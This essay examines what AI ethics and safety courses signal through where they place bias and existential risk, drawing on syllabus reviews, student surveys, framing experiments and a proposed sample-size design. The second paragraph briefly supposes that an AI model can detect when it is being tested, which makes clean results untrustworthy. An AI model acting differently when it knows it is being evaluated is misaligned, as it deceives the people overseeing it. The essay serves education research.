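Suppose a safety course has 24 sessions, and the only one on bias is the 23rd. Students may infer from its position that engineers should think about bias once the real work is finished. They have also probably chosen their final projects by then. The null curriculum is everything that one session leaves out, such as whether a firm should use software to rank people at all. A graduate who has never heard that question may not think to ask it at work.

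An ethics course can do the same to existential risk. At Michigan, the only session on it comes at the end of a unit on self-driving cars, so students could mistake loss of control for a kind of vehicle fault, or for science fiction that the instructor felt obliged to mention. They would probably not learn how hard it is to test a model that can detect when it is being tested, and if they later work at an AI company, they may accept a clean test result without question.

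Every course omits almost everything, and students can only read something into an omission if they expected the topic to be covered. A safety course that omits tax law doesn't lead them to think tax law is unimportant. Their expectations depend partly on the course's title, so omitting bias could imply more about its importance in a course called "AI Safety" than in one called "Catastrophic Risks from AI", where it implies very little.

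A topic's late place in the schedule is also ambiguous, because courses that build on earlier material often put their most advanced topics last. The final lecture of Stanford's autumn 2024 safety course covered how to supervise advanced AI systems, which is not a minor topic in the field. A late session on bias looks like an afterthought mainly when nothing earlier in the course leads up to it.

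### Where AI courses have put ethics

The best-known evidence on where courses place ethics in the schedule is now mostly of historical interest. In *More Than “If Time Allows”*, Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020) studied 51 American courses from before ChatGPT, 31 on AI ethics and 20 technical courses that included some ethics. Most of the technical courses left ethics to the last two classes. One raised it on the first day, and another listed it as a discussion topic "if time allows".

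Those 20 courses were unusual in covering ethics at all. They came largely from an earlier review of nearly 200 courses, in which only 12% of the technical ones mentioned any ethics topic. A more recent review, *How AI Ethics is Taught*, found AI ethics in 83 of 955 syllabi (just under 9%). The two reviews selected courses differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that coverage has fallen.

Among the 31 ethics courses, 87% covered bias and 32% listed privacy as a separate topic. Existential threats came up under "philosophy/morality", which 45% of the courses included, and superintelligence came up under "future of AI", which 26% included. Both categories also contain many other topics, such as the meaning of life and the future of jobs, so these percentages don't measure how many courses taught existential risk.

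Garrett and colleagues believe that explicitly including ethics in a technical course is an important signal to students that ethics is part of practicing AI. That's plausible, but they read syllabi and didn't ask any students. They also note that instructors may discuss ethics without listing it on the syllabus.

For *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) collected 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions and wrote a rubric with 20 criteria, such as whether the learning outcomes were clearly connected to algorithmic fairness. They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score every syllabus from the perspectives of an instructor, a department chair, an internal evaluator and an external evaluator.

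The simulated instructor and internal evaluator gave similar, fairly high scores on several criteria related to fairness, while the simulated chair was much harsher. Overall agreement among the four evaluators was weak to moderate. But all four were the same model with different prompts, so the results don't show how real chairs read a syllabus. The model was also bad at counting, and once reported more syllabi than the dataset contained. Andrews and colleagues checked its counts by hand.

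Course documents are good evidence for simple facts, such as that four of the courses used Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* as a main reading and that many syllabi mentioned ways of reducing bias. Andrews and colleagues caution that such a mention doesn't show the level at which a course teaches the subject. It shows even less about what students think the instructor considers important.

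### What students seem to pick up

There is some evidence that students absorb a programme's priorities. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (Cech, 2014) followed engineering students at four American colleges and found that their interest in public welfare declined during their studies and didn't recover among those who took engineering jobs. Students saw ethical and social issues as less central to their programmes than technical skills, and Cech links this to their weak commitment to public welfare.

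In slides about the study, Cech calls it a "silver lining" that a programme's emphases influence students, since this means programmes can also re-engage them. But the study covers whole degrees, and one elective is a small part of a degree. The four colleges also had similar results despite their different histories, so it's hard to know what a programme with very different priorities would achieve.

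*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) compared students' concerns with what ethics courses usually teach. It asked 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States how they would feel about their work contributing to five kinds of harm. Military use was among the harms that worried them least, and 48% had no concern about it. An earlier review of ethics syllabi had found that just over half covered privacy and surveillance, but none covered military applications.

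This fits the null curriculum well, but it's only a correlation, and the results for the environment fit less well. Garrett and colleagues found almost nothing about sustainability in AI courses, yet only 21% of the students in the survey had no concern about working for a company that harms the environment. But only 9% were strongly concerned, compared with 22% for privacy. So whether students' concerns match what they are taught depends on which of these figures you use.

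The survey also suggests that courses have limited influence on what students do. Nearly all the respondents had some ethics teaching in their degree, but they ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six listed considerations when choosing a job.

More teaching time doesn't necessarily help. In *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied University of Toronto students who took ethics modules in several computing courses. They concluded that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to sustain students' positive attitudes and their confidence in dealing with ethical issues. According to Abdalla and colleagues, taking several modules in one semester didn't raise that confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, but a later module brought them back up.

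If these results apply to safety courses, three sessions on bias in a single week might improve students' attitudes less than three spread over the term. No one asked students to rank bias against extinction, so the results don't show how they would. Students who are keen on fairness after one session may still lack the skills to test a hiring model.

### Grades, readings and guest lecturers

Two subjects can get the same amount of class time but very different treatment. In the three-credit version of the Texas course, bias got one week (week 10), as did alignment and existential threats (week 13), and the schedule lists no major assignment for either week. But students had already earned credit for learning a basic lesson about bias. Xu, Procko and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Full-Scale AI Literacy Course Accessible to All* that students trained an image classifier in the machine learning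 assignment a few weeks earlier and saw how high overall accuracy can hide poor performance on underrepresented categories.

None of the five major assignments included a comparable exercise on alignment, though students could write about it in the final ethics project, which examined one significant risk of an AI tool of their choice. The course met a university ethics requirement and spent its first five weeks on ethical theories and codes of ethics, so by week 10 students already had ways of thinking about unfair treatment. Texas gave bias and existential risk the same number of sessions, but the assignments and earlier ethics material gave bias more weight.

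Grading rules can also make a reading more or less important to students without taking up class time. At Stanford in 2024, weekly quizzes covered the lectures and required readings, and optional readings only if a lecturer had discussed them. The final project counted for a third of the grade and peer reviews for a tenth, which apparently left more than half for quizzes. A busy student would have had good reason to skip an optional paper on fairness.

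It's harder to say what students infer from a guest lecturer. Stanford's 2024 course used guests for technical governance and the validation of AI systems as well as for "Multivalue Alignment and AI Ethics", though a guest in the ethics session could still suggest that ethics is somebody else's job. Harvard's students liked the guest lectures best, and in an early survey of a separate Harvard programme that brings ethics into computing courses, 85% of students said a guest lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues. A guest lecture on ethics probably does more harm if the regular instructor never mentions the subject again.

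Degree requirements also signal priorities to students. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (2026) analysed 66 AI majors and 87 AI minors, and found that more than a third of the majors but just under a quarter of the minors require a course on ethics in AI. Casey Fiesler, one of Garrett's co-authors, thinks computer scientists often treat ethics as a specialism partly because universities teach it that way. In How We Get To Next's *Together in Public*, she compares computing to a construction site, where safety engineers audit procedures but nobody else may leave live wires lying around. This is a problem for the separate-courses view, since students may infer from a separate ethics course that bias is only for specialists, and from a separate safety course that catastrophic risk is too.

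### Stanford's statement about authors

The 2024 Stanford syllabus also states that much of the recent writing on existential risk, especially on longtermism, comes from "white male residents of high income countries". It says the course has deliberately drawn on a broader range of scholars, and it encourages students to consider how authors' social, economic and political positions affect their views.

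This is an odd fit for the schedule, where no session title mentions existential risk or longtermism. The statement also refers students with concerns to a Professor Barrett, while the regular lecturer is named only as "Max". It may have come from another syllabus, or Barrett may have been the professor formally responsible for the course. The statement appears among the course policies, between the honour code and the arrangements for disabled students.

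The statement could still be useful. A student who distrusts longtermism learns that saying so is acceptable, and anyone can compare the promise with the reading list. But without a session on the subject, students get no practice working out how an author's position affects an argument. They might just learn to discount arguments by white men, which won't help them find mistakes in those arguments. A class could instead read Gebru and Torres beside Häggström and discuss which disagreements come from the authors' circumstances and which from evidence about AI.

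Assigning work by a diverse group of authors also doesn't ensure that a course covers a range of harms. A course could assign papers on scheming by researchers from ten countries and still include nothing on discrimination, so an instructor who wants students to take discrimination seriously has to teach it as a topic.

### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

According to the distraction argument, people who hear a lot about extinction will care less about present-day harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 from Britain and 1,500 from the United States, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

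The researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. One group of participants saw five headlines about existential risk, another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms:

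| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
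| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted values correct for testing many hypotheses, which will produce some low p-values by chance.

Six of the seven changes are positive, whereas crowding out would make them negative. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. A rough calculation from the third experiment's published figures gives a range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. People in every group there also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future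 Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is good evidence that mentioning extinction doesn't automatically make people stop caring about bias, but it's weaker evidence about the effects of a course. Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, and the participants answered soon afterwards. Students spend months with an instructor whose judgment they have some reason to trust, do graded work on the subject, and get to know classmates who chose the same course. The effects could build up over a term, or wear off as students learn to argue back.

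An event at Harvard in March 2026 was closer to a class in length, at about an hour. Soares gave a talk, Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, and none lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

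Most students in an ethics course are probably more like the newcomers, so one session on existential risk could affect them more than its share of class time suggests. But the surveyed audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The survey also had no question about present-day harms, so it can't show whether concern about them changed.

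If a course on catastrophic risk has no session on discrimination, students might finish it as concerned about discrimination as before but with no idea how to measure it. They also usually write one final project and start out in one job, so they may have to choose which kind of harm to work on, even if they can worry about both.

### How to measure the signal

Nobody seems to have tested whether students infer priorities from the division of class time. A study could compare two versions of a 24-session safety course, one with a single session on bias in the last week and the other with four spread over the term. The first version would have three more sessions on technical methods. Both versions would need to fit the same catalogue description, and students would need to know about the experiment.

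Students would answer the same questions at the start and end of term, and again six months later. They could rate each harm separately, as in the Zurich experiments, and then divide 100 hours of research between bias and loss of control, which would force them to choose. Several of Kestin and Soares's questions would also work, along with matching questions about discrimination.

The most useful question to ask students would be which harms they think their instructor considers most important. If the four-session group knows more about bias but gives the same answer as the other group, the students have learned from the extra sessions without taking the added time as a sign of the instructor's priorities. It would also help to ask what they think most people in the field believe, because students can be badly wrong about this. In the survey by Abdalla and colleagues, 22% of respondents were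 strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1% thought that was the typical view in their field.

The study would have to be large. For two groups of equal size, the number of students needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If d is 0.3, or 0.6 points on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, n is about 175.

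Harvard's course had about 70 students. An experiment with 35 in each group could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.67 standard deviations, which is a lot to expect from three sessions. Repeating the experiment for five years would provide enough students, but AI would change so much by then that the first and last classes would be taking very different courses. Some students also won't answer the final survey. At the response rate in Harvard's evaluation, each version would need about 325 students to get 175 answers.

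Assigning individual students to versions would be difficult anyway, because friends share notes and timetables clash. Assigning whole classes is easier, but classmates influence each other and have the same instructor, so 30 students from one class provide less information than 30 from different classes. To correct for this, multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students who answer in each class and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between classes. With 30 students per class, the results are:

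| Assumed ρ | Students per version | Classes per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 226 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 429 | 15 |
| 0.10 | 683 | 23 |

Even the most favourable of these assumptions requires 16 classes in total, so several universities would have to take part. Ideally, each instructor would teach both versions, because otherwise a few charismatic lecturers could distort the comparison.

If students did take class time as a signal of priorities, the signal could still be accurate. An instructor who thinks extinction matters more than bias may be happy for students to notice. The result would matter more to instructors who put bias last for practical reasons, such as a guest's availability, and don't want students to infer anything from the order. They could explain the schedule on the first day. A third version of the course could test whether a two-minute explanation is enough, though this would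 take another 15 classes if ρ is 0.05.
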